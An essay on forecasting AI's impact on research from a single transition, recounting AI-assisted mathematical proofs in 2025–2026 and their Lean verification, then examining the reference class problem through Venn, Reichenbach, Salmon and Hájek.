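# Forecasting AI's effect on research from a single transition: the reference class problem

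## Reasoning from one case: the question and its terms

Forecasting from a single transition means predicting what a technology will do in one place from what it, or some earlier technology, did in another. A transition here is a change, within a few years, in what the people in a field can do or in what the field needs them for. Such forecasts became common in late November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

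People soon began to ask which science AI would upend next. The New York Times ran the headline "A.I. Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?", and the same question appeared in Swedish in Omni's *Först matematiken* ("First mathematics"). *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, a neuroscientist's blog post (Neuroskeptic, 2026), raised a broader question: if AI can solve this, surely it can solve all the problems in science as well? Alpöge himself wrote of "one dawn across science of something far greater", a line that Romero (2026) quotes with some suspicion in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business and technology outlet Huxiu, even gave a timescale, putting physics about six to twelve months behind mathematics.

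The idea predates the Riemann proof. In early October, Frank (2026) responded in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* to people who said, based on the results OpenAI had published by then, that AI would soon "solve physics" and cure cancer.

Written out, the inference runs roughly like this:

1. Within a few months of 2026, AI became able to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics.
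2. Physics (or chemistry, or medicine) resembles mathematics in whatever made that possible.
3. Therefore AI will soon solve some of the hardest problems in physics (or chemistry, or medicine).

People rarely state line 2, but line 3 does not follow without it. Line 2 is also vague, since "whatever made that possible" could mean the exactness of the problems, the amount of written material a model can learn from, the ease of checking an answer, the money spent, or several of these. And because line 3 contains the word "soon", the field must also resemble mathematics in whatever determines how fast the change happens. A field could be similar enough for AI to transform it, but the transformation could still take thirty years.

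Most of the public disagreement is about line 2, even when people don't put it that way. A physicist writing in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) grants that a valid proof settles a question in mathematics but argues that only observation settles a question about nature. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) arranges the sciences on a scale from deductive (conclusions follow from axioms) to inductive (conclusions rest on observations), with pure mathematics the most exposed to AI and theoretical computer science next. Neuroskeptic expects quick progress in physics and much less in biology, where a missing proof almost never holds up the work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open whether the proof is a sign that superintelligence is close or reflects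 an ability that doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding.

### Two forms of the inference

The argument above keeps the technology fixed and changes the field, which makes it a *field-to-field* inference. Such inferences can also start from fields other than mathematics. Boston Review printed an older example in five numbered lines, paraphrased here: people said that no AI could ever solve the board game Go; the program AlphaZero solved it; Go is a game; mathematics is a game too; so AI will "solve" mathematics. Unusually, the premise that the two fields are alike is explicit here, so a reader can ask whether mathematics is a game and whether being a game is what allowed AI to solve Go. Others reason from games to mathematics more loosely. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that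 the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a famously unexpected move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Romero wonders whether mathematics will become a pastime, as chess is for people who know they cannot beat the machines.

A *technology-to-technology* inference starts from one earlier invention, or one earlier wave of them, and reasons to AI as a whole. Jim Halverson, a theoretical physicist at Northeastern University who advises an AI start-up, gives an example in an article that Bigganchinta published in Bengali on whether physics is next. He says that many people compare the present with the nuclear age or the industrial revolution, and that just as the industrial revolution gave us skyscrapers, AI will let physicists build intellectual skyscrapers. He assumes, without saying so, that AI will do for thinking what machinery did for building.

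The computer serves as the earlier case at least as often. Techno-Science's *After Claude’s breakthrough, will mathematicians change careers?* starts with calculators, which automated arithmetic, then turns to computers, which made possible calculations that nobody could do by hand. It presents AI as the next step, a "proving machine", with the mathematician as something like a research director. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions, and the models solved more than half. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, as saying, "It's very likely that this technology is bigger than the computer." A forecaster who agrees still has to decide what "bigger" means. It might mean more papers, faster change or fewer jobs, and the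 computer's history would provide different evidence about each.

These inferences can fail independently. The field-to-field inference fails if the result in mathematics depended on a feature that physics lacks. The technology-to-technology inference fails if the effect of steam power or the computer depended on a feature that AI lacks. Showing that physics is very like mathematics therefore shows nothing about whether AI is like the steam engine, though arguments about the future of science often switch between the two inferences within a paragraph.

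### The forecaster's vocabulary

Suppose a family wants to know whether its new kitchen will be ready by Christmas. The builder has fitted twenty kitchens and finished fourteen of them late. Those twenty kitchens are a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Here the outcome is lateness, and its base rate is 14/20, or 70 percent.

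The family can now forecast in two ways. It can take the *outside view*, predicting from how similar past cases turned out, and conclude there is a 70 percent chance of Christmas dinner at the grandparents' house. Or it can take the *inside view* and reason from the particulars: the cabinets are already in the garage, the plumber is coming on the 3rd, and the tiler needs four days, so everything should be ready by the 15th. Both methods are reasonable, and they often give different forecasts.

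The outside view has its own difficulty. The same kitchen belongs to both the class of kitchens in old houses and the class of jobs begun in November. Each class has its own base rate, and we cannot decide from the records alone which class to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

The argument "AI did it to mathematics, so physics is next" is an outside view with a reference class of one, so its base rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. Neuroskeptic takes more of an inside view when he asks how the AI found its proof, what the proof-checking software contributed to the search, and what a biologist has that could do the same job.

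That software performs what mathematicians call machine checking. A *machine-checked proof* is written in a formal language, such as Lean, so that a program can verify every step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* compares it with a school answer that shows its working. The program accepts a line only if it follows from the lines above, regardless of the proof's length or elegance. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to make sure that this statement matches the intended problem.

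Forecasts also need an agreed way to be scored. *Resolution criteria* are the written conditions for settling a forecasting question or a bet. If the family bets the builder fifty dollars that the kitchen won't be "finished" by Christmas, and on Christmas Eve the oven works but two cupboard doors are missing, both sides will think they have won because they never defined "finished".

The same trouble can arise with much bigger questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) about the Millennium problems, seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Understanding AI, they gave a 10 percent probability that anyone would solve another of them by the end of 2026. But a proof can be announced, then machine-checked, then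 understood by other mathematicians, then accepted for the prize, and months or years may separate these stages. Unless the question defines "solved", people are left to argue afterwards about which stage they meant.

### Capability and effect

A *capability* is what an AI system can do when somebody tests it, while an *effect on a field* is a change in the field. The difference is clear in theoretical physics because a very good test of capability became available there in 2026.

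Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and his colleagues asked other physicists for small, real results they had worked out but never published, so that no model could have memorized the answers. A top expert in the field needs about a day to solve one of these problems (Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, 2026). In September, leading models could solve about 60 percent of the problems collected by then. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of the final 50, at an average cost of less than three dollars each (Huxiu, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？*, 2026). In several cases where the model flagged the answer key as wrong, the physicist who had set the problem rechecked the calculation and found a mistake.

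That is a startling capability, but physics itself has changed much less evenly. Huxiu reports that submissions to the high-energy theory section of the preprint server arXiv rose by about 30 percent over the year before, after two decades in which they never grew by more than 8 percent a year. The count doesn't show how many of the extra papers AI contributed to, or how many are good. Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for the time being. Physicists do not yet credit AI with a major discovery. A forecaster who knew only about the 49 out of 50 in advance could not have predicted any of this.

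It matters which effect a forecast is about. The most obvious is the number of results, which is easy to count. Methods can also change. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, describes mathematicians as used to being both telescope and astronomer, and argues that AI is ending that arrangement. Training is at risk wherever supervisors have relied on problems of a suitable size for beginners. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician of 45 years' standing writes that AI can now do many of the problems that would once have made a doctoral thesis. Funding might also be affected. Rado's Radical Reflections, a personal blog, points out that mathematicians justify most of their grants by the uses other people find for their work, and that this justification weakens if engineers start getting the mathematics they need directly from an AI. The blogger admits that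 this is still rather hypothetical.

Human understanding is harder to count and easier to forget. In mathematics it used to arrive with the proof, because nobody could check a proof without following it. Machine checking breaks that link, and Alpöge concedes that he does not yet fully understand his own. How much this matters depends on what one thinks mathematicians are for. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls a theorem of his whose proof was straightforward; the hard part was to sense that something like it should be true and to find the concepts that made it easy to state. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) suggests that mathematicians prize open problems partly because solving one is the easiest way to show that they have done something new and interesting. On either account AI could multiply the results while adding little to what anybody understands. (Critics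 may reply that mathematicians discovered the importance of understanding just when machines began to prove theorems, which is the complaint about moving the goalposts.)

Forecasters who agree about what AI can do have described opposite outcomes for jobs, the effect people most want to know about. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a talk in which Litt sketched a future where AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts, and human expertise in mathematics disappears. He thinks this extreme outcome unlikely. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, starts from the same breakthroughs but predicts a shortage of people, because AI will be so hard to control that every industry will need skilled humans to steer it. Predicting how many people will have work from what a machine can do requires assumptions about prices,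 demand and trust that cannot be drawn from the test results.

Cash machines are the standard example of a forecast that is right about what a machine will do but wrong about how it will affect jobs. Someone in 1980 might have predicted that machines would soon hand out banknotes as reliably as a teller, and that American banks would therefore employ far fewer tellers by 2010. Hundreds of thousands of machines were installed, but the economist James Bessen found that the number of tellers in the United States held steady and even rose a little over those decades. A city branch that had needed about twenty tellers in the late 1980s could manage with about thirteen by 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the remaining tellers spent more of their time selling loans and looking after customers. Teller numbers have since fallen as people moved their banking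 to their phones, so the same forecast with "eventually" in place of "by 2010" might now be considered correct.

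## The case in hand: AI and mathematics, 2025 to 2026

Most of these forecasts draw on the same sixteen months. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal level in a competition for school pupils, and in November 2026 another helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Few people dispute that these events happened, but how well they support a forecast depends mainly on what people contributed to each result and how many attempts failed, which headlines rarely mention.

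### From olympiad problems to open ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of them and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, earning them a combined silver-medal score. AlphaProof worked in Lean and had trained on about 80 million formal statements. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose DeepMind model that reasons in ordinary language, solved five of the new problems, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). AlphaProof had to prove from scratch any theorem that Lean's library lacked, whereas Deep Think could rely on known results, as mathematicians do. However, olympiad setters already know the answers to their problems and choose ones that a gifted teenager can finish in an hour or two.

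On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős conjectured 80 years ago that among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements that exceed his limit. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports OpenAI's claim that the system did this autonomously, though people had chosen what to ask it. People had to check the result themselves at first. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long campaigned for Lean, immediately asked whether anyone had formalized the counterexample. No one had, he recalls in a post quoted by skybrian in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*.

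According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced on Twitter in July that the Jacobian conjecture is false in higher dimensions and that Claude Fable had found the counterexample. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials never flattens space near any point, as measured by a determinant, then another polynomial map undoes it. A proposed counterexample is unusually easy to check. A computer can calculate the determinant, and if the map sends two different points to the same place, nothing can undo it.

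On 1 August OpenAI published ten results, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes as "a selection". According to a company statement quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the price of the tokens (the units of text that a model produces and customers pay for) was roughly $2,000 for all ten solutions. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model afterwards formalized the arguments. OpenAI also said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. But experts who read the nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This doesn't invalidate the proofs, but if the model relied on recent work, it may do less well on problems that nobody has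 begun to solve.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that such a flow can blow up.

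By the company's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, staff heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and then set their new model to work on all the open ones. The agents (copies of the model that work in parallel and message one another) had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The company used roughly 10,000 agents, and executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Five weeks earlier, the company had priced ten solutions at $2,000.

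People had done much of the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had noticed that the official problem includes a term for an outside force on the fluid, which most experts leave out because they expect it to make no difference. The two mathematicians saw that this term might offer a way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their method about a year before the announcement. Scientific American reports that he worked with Levent Alpöge, who used Anthropic's models, and that on 15 August they proved that the simpler equations for a frictionless fluid blow up.

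Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI tackled the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using this method on a related one, which OpenAI denied to Scientific American. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The dispute matters to forecasters because agents that start from a bare statement of the problem have done something harder than agents whose operators know which method is working. Even by OpenAI's account, its staff had heard that some of these problems were close to being solved, which is useful to know when deciding where to spend millions of dollars.

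Mathematicians also argue about whether a proof that uses the outside force answers the question they had in mind. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, treats the logic as settled because members of the community ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves. Understanding AI reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on 20 November, but hardly anyone noticed because Alpöge made another announcement that day.

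### The October release and the Riemann hypothesis

Before that, on 6 October, OpenAI released several hundred manuscripts at once, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. In November Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, put the number of manuscripts at 719, while Understanding AI reports 706 significant results. The lower figures may reflect withdrawn manuscripts or different ways of counting.

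One of the manuscripts proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis says that the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, all have a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that none of these zeros has a real part of 1 or more, but they could not rule out real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that the real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see this proved in his lifetime. Researchers who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas in it.

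Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's announcement of that day and ends on 16 November with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. His four-page note, which Zvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, is also the main evidence for who did what. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting using a trick from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge combined two ideas in a toy version of the problem and steered Claude towards the right full-scale version. In that version, a chain of transformations called theta lifts could imitate the missing trick, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. He says there were tens of such contributions and that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

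In a press report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces, Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. That may be right, but the account of their work comes from Alpöge himself. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that he found the proof when the company was about to make its stock market debut. He warns in a footnote that his description of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". He didn't say which version of Claude he had used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

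He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no ordinary paper. Newspapers repeated his remark that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called the remark a joke. He conceded that the code was "full of garbage". On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines and a more readable version in about 300,000.

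A person working without AI may also have been close to a proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on the hypothesis for almost twelve years. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the draft credible. Vakil later reported that several people, with help from AI, had found possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. AI brought the proof forward by months if the draft can be repaired, and by an unknown amount of time if it can't.

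In the newest claim, announced on 29 November, the start-up Axiom Math said it had extended the method to further families of zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code compiles but assumes three outside theorems without proving them. Someone still has to confirm that these assumptions match the published theorems.

### What a Lean check guarantees

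Lean has a large outer layer that translates what a person or a model writes into very small logical steps, and a small inner program, the kernel, that accepts or rejects each step. If the kernel is sound, the conclusion of any proof it accepts follows from the axioms. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* goes through four questions that Buzzard set out on 12 November to ask about any proof "checked in Lean": whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

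The formal statement can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 as natural numbers gives 0. Someone who forgets this can write a trivial statement that looks like a famous conjecture, and Lean will certify the proof. The Riemann case is reassuring because Alpöge did not write the statement himself. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that his code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.

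Lean itself could also have flaws. In September the security firm Trail of Bits showed, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), that a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1 let a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass as checked. Lean's developers have since patched it. The best protection is to run several kernels written separately in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to share a bug (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a second kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations behind the five theorems without an error, and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Six kernels later accepted the short version, including two that come with their own proof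 that they cannot accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, put the chance that something is wrong at about zero, and there is little reason to put it much higher.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026) maps the argument as one hard estimate about primes followed by two well-understood steps. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with AI help, reduces the corresponding inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Other people have posted expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also written largely with AI, and no human has yet reviewed either in full. Buzzard told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how far Claude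 produced new theory and how far it recombined existing techniques. The answer would help anyone who wants to extrapolate to other fields. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider a prize until at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet.

### Unreported failures, costs and logs

In February, when OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it released its attempts at all ten problems of the First Proof challenge. Other people had chosen those problems, so an outsider could count the misses as well as the hits. Most of the later announcements lack a denominator of this kind. Willison remarked in August that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without reaching a solution. (He took the $2,000 to be the price of each problem, where OpenAI's text gives it as the total.)

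If the ten August results came from twelve attempts, the model solves most of the long-standing problems it is given, and a physicist with one favourite problem has reason to be excited. If they came from a thousand attempts, the success rate is 1 percent, and the method works mainly for people who have a thousand good problems and don't mind which ones get solved. Mathematics has long lists of open problems, so even a 1 percent success rate could produce many headlines.

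We have slightly more information for September. OpenAI said that its agents had used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The other problems therefore took about 170 billion, more than half the total. They included every other open Millennium problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI did not announce a solution to any of those Millennium problems that month.

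Anthropic did report one failure. In August it said that Claude had been unable to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function while trying. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the result, and Anthropic says that a formalized version passed a standard Lean check. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier, but it was solved three months later. A failure last summer is therefore weak evidence about this winter's model, so a list of failures would need dates and model versions to be of much use.

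The surviving logs also have gaps. In one transcript of a mathematical run, Anthropic left out the model's private reasoning and showed only how long each pause lasted. Claude wrote the explanatory notes afterwards. Anthropic does not seem to have published how many agents and tokens the Riemann proof used, or what it cost. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether a university could repeat the work or whether it takes the budget of a large AI company.

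### Effects on mathematicians

The fullest account of how mathematicians use AI comes from Understanding AI, whose reporter interviewed more than twenty mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. They most often used it to learn about techniques from unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. He now pays $200 a month for a model that points him to the results he needs, fills gaps in his proofs and reviews his drafts, but he chooses the project and methods beforehand. Another mathematician had ChatGPT construct an example he needed for part of a larger project.

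Many of those interviewed were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was not. He expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do, and was leaving to join OpenAI's safety team. Yu Deng, another of that week's medallists, thought people would supply theories and frameworks while AI handled the technical details. They all spoke before the ten results, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, so fewer of them may be optimistic now.

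Since 2024, Buzzard has led an effort, funded by a five-year grant, to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (The Next Web) reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in eleven days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from this, and the theorem did already have a proof. Standards of checking are shifting too. Computational Complexity (2026) reported that in September Buckmaster released three results with Lean-verified proofs but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

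AI may make mathematicians less open about their work. After Navier–Stokes, Terence Tao of UCLA wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that a rumour about somebody's project can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. In one early sign of this, Masullo avoided AI partly because he did not trust it with his ideas, according to Conrad. Conrad himself worried that a model might produce a proof without giving due credit. He was also furious that Alpöge had released a proof Alpöge did not fully understand.

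The fears of losing funding and of running out of problems for beginners are reasonable. Two of the people interviewed in Philadelphia pointed to a White House report that argues for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and uses AI in mathematics as a case study. But nobody seems to have measured whether mathematics departments have lost grants, admitted fewer students or hired fewer people because of AI. Nor has anyone shown whether mathematicians now understand more than they did in July 2025. Most students who began a doctorate this autumn will finish around 2031, so the effect on their careers will take longer to appear than the whole run of results from the olympiad to Riemann took.

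## The reference class problem

A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will transform theoretical physics can compare physics with mathematics, with the other sciences, or with every craft that machines have taken over. These comparisons lead to different forecasts, so the forecaster has to choose among them. The logician John Venn described the same difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), using life insurance as his main example.

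### Venn's consumptive Englishman

Venn imagines a man, John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Suppose that 98 out of 100 thirty-year-old men live for another year, as do 90 out of 100 residents of India and 20 out of 100 people with cancer. All three figures can be true at once, and all apply to Smith. An insurer can't tell which to use by learning more about Smith, because he has countless attributes and each puts him in another class.

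The problem is mild when the classes are nested, as when one is Englishmen and the other is Yorkshiremen. Venn advises moving to narrower classes, whose members have more in common with Smith, and stopping when too few people are left for a stable average.

The problem is much worse when the classes merely overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). These statistics don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because both could be correct whether nearly all such men die there or nearly all recover. Venn admits that in practice we would rely on the figure for consumptives, since the man's disease probably matters more to his health than his birthplace does. But that is medical knowledge, which the two statistics don't contain. The proper remedy is to collect statistics on consumptive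 Englishmen in Madeira.

Theoretical physics also fits more than one reference class. It resembles mathematics, where AI has just done extremely well, because its daily work is largely calculation. But it makes claims about nature that only observation can settle, like biology, where Neuroskeptic expects AI to do much less. Counting what happened to sciences that combine these two features could settle which comparison to use, but capable AI is too new for anyone to have such a count.

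Venn also noticed that publishing a forecast can spoil it. His insurer could use either table without losing money until the consumptive English discovered that consumptives paid less and all began to insure as consumptives. That would change the groups behind both tables, and the premiums would no longer match the risks. Venn calls such forecasts "suicidal" prophecies. Forecasts about AI can also help fulfil themselves. If enough students hear that physics is next and study something else, the field will have fewer young theorists in 2035 even if the models turn out less capable than expected.

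### Narrow classes and homogeneous ones

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned much the same advice into a rule, that we should use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Wesley Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, points out that narrowness and reliability conflict, since a narrower class usually has fewer cases and less reliable statistics. Reichenbach knew this, and thought that practical considerations often decide the choice. He also thought that a probability strictly belongs to a whole sequence of events, so that "the probability that Smith dies this year" is only a convenient fiction.

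The rule soon runs out of cases when applied to physics. The closest class would be something like "theoretical sciences whose practitioners have had research-grade AI for several years", which is empty. Without "for several years", it contains mathematics and perhaps theoretical computer science, so the forecaster has only one or two cases. Reichenbach would widen the class until the statistics became reliable, perhaps to all the instruments that scientists have ever adopted. But nobody has a trustworthy list of those, because we remember instruments like the telescope, which changed astronomy, and forget the ones that changed nothing.

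The rule works much better on a smaller question, such as whether GPT-6 Astra will solve another of Raju's unpublished physics problems. Those problems are a narrow class with fairly good statistics, so the model's score of 49 out of 50 is a sensible base rate. Whether AI will transform physics is a question with hardly any past cases, and the score can't serve as a base rate for it.

When two classes overlap and nobody has studied the overlap, Reichenbach thought the only remedy was to go and study it. Paul Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that we can often do better. His example is Robert, who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. In Robert's building, 60 percent of the people in south-facing apartments own a car, as do 40 percent of the people on the third floor. Thorn pairs every south-facing resident with every third-floor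 resident and keeps only the pairs in which both people own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself must be among them. If the two rates are r₁ and r₂, the share of these pairs who own cars is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

which for Robert is 0.24/0.48, or 50 percent. Venn's consumptive Englishman also has a 50 percent chance of benefiting from Madeira, since his two rates are 10 and 90 percent (if we assume that Madeira helps everyone it doesn't harm).

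That seems fair enough, but the formula leaves out how common the outcome is overall. Suppose that 10 percent of a doctor's patients have a certain disease, and that each of two symptoms raises the figure to 30 percent. If the symptoms occur independently among both the sick and the healthy, a patient with both has about a 62 percent chance of having the disease. Thorn's formula gives 16 percent, roughly half the figure for either symptom alone. A forecaster who thinks that AI will transform few fields could make the same mistake by using the formula to combine the record of mathematical fields with that of well-funded fields.

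Salmon changed the rule to recommend the *broadest homogeneous* class. A property is statistically relevant to an outcome if members of the class with that property have a different rate of the outcome from the class as a whole. A class is homogeneous if no relevant property divides it, leaving aside properties that already refer to the outcome. In Salmon's version, John Smith is a 42-year-old American steeplejack with advanced lung cancer, and we want to know whether he will be alive in ten years. We should narrow the class by his age, job and illness, which all change the rate of survival, but not by his eye colour or license plate number, which don't. Dividing the class by eye colour would leave us with fewer cases, and they would be no more like Smith in any way that affects survival.

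The broad classes that people use for physics probably all fail this test. "The sciences" include fields where a computer can check an answer in minutes and fields where checking takes a ten-year trial, and it would be surprising if AI transformed both at the same rate. "Technologies" include things as different as the telescope and the fax machine. "Automated crafts" include both work that customers buy more of when it gets cheaper and work that they don't, and the history of bank tellers suggests that this difference matters a great deal for jobs.

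But a forecaster can't calculate how much ease of checking matters. That would require several sciences where checking is easy and several where it isn't, all of which had had capable AI for long enough to show the effect. Salmon calls a class "epistemically homogeneous" when we know or suspect that it is mixed but don't know how to divide it. He adds, in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, that such ignorance doesn't make a class truly homogeneous. Most broad classes of sciences are epistemically homogeneous, or close to it.

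Salmon (1974), in *Comments on ‘Hempel's ambiguity’ by J. Alberto Coffa*, takes up some critics' doubt that truly homogeneous classes exist, apart from trivial ones in which every member has the outcome or none does. His best example of a nontrivial class is a sample of radioactive material, in which a certain share of the atoms decay in a given time and nothing indicates beforehand which ones will. Sciences differ in their histories, budgets and personalities, so they are unlikely to be this uniform. Even if they were, no one could confirm it, because, as *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out, a requirement covering every possible way of dividing the data is impossible to verify with finite data.

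Salmon himself showed that even perfect homogeneity would not always give a single answer. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn in an order that isn't random. A quarter of the prime-numbered draws (the second, third, fifth and so on) are red, and three quarters of the even-numbered draws are red. Neither group can be divided further in a relevant way. The second draw is the only one in both groups, because 2 is the only even prime, so there is no larger overlap that could settle whether its probability of being red is a quarter or three quarters.

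Salmon saw no comparable difficulty in defining the outcome. If we ask about red balls, we have already decided which balls count, but we usually haven't decided what counts as a transformation of physics. Submissions in high-energy theory have risen by about 30 percent, and a forecaster has to decide whether that is already a transformation. The choice of outcome also affects which past cases are useful. Bank tellers may be a fair comparison for a forecast about jobs, but they don't help with a forecast of the number of important discoveries.

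### Hájek's argument

All these rules treat a probability as a frequency, and many philosophers saw the reference class problem as a good reason to abandon that view. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the main rival accounts of probability have the same problem.

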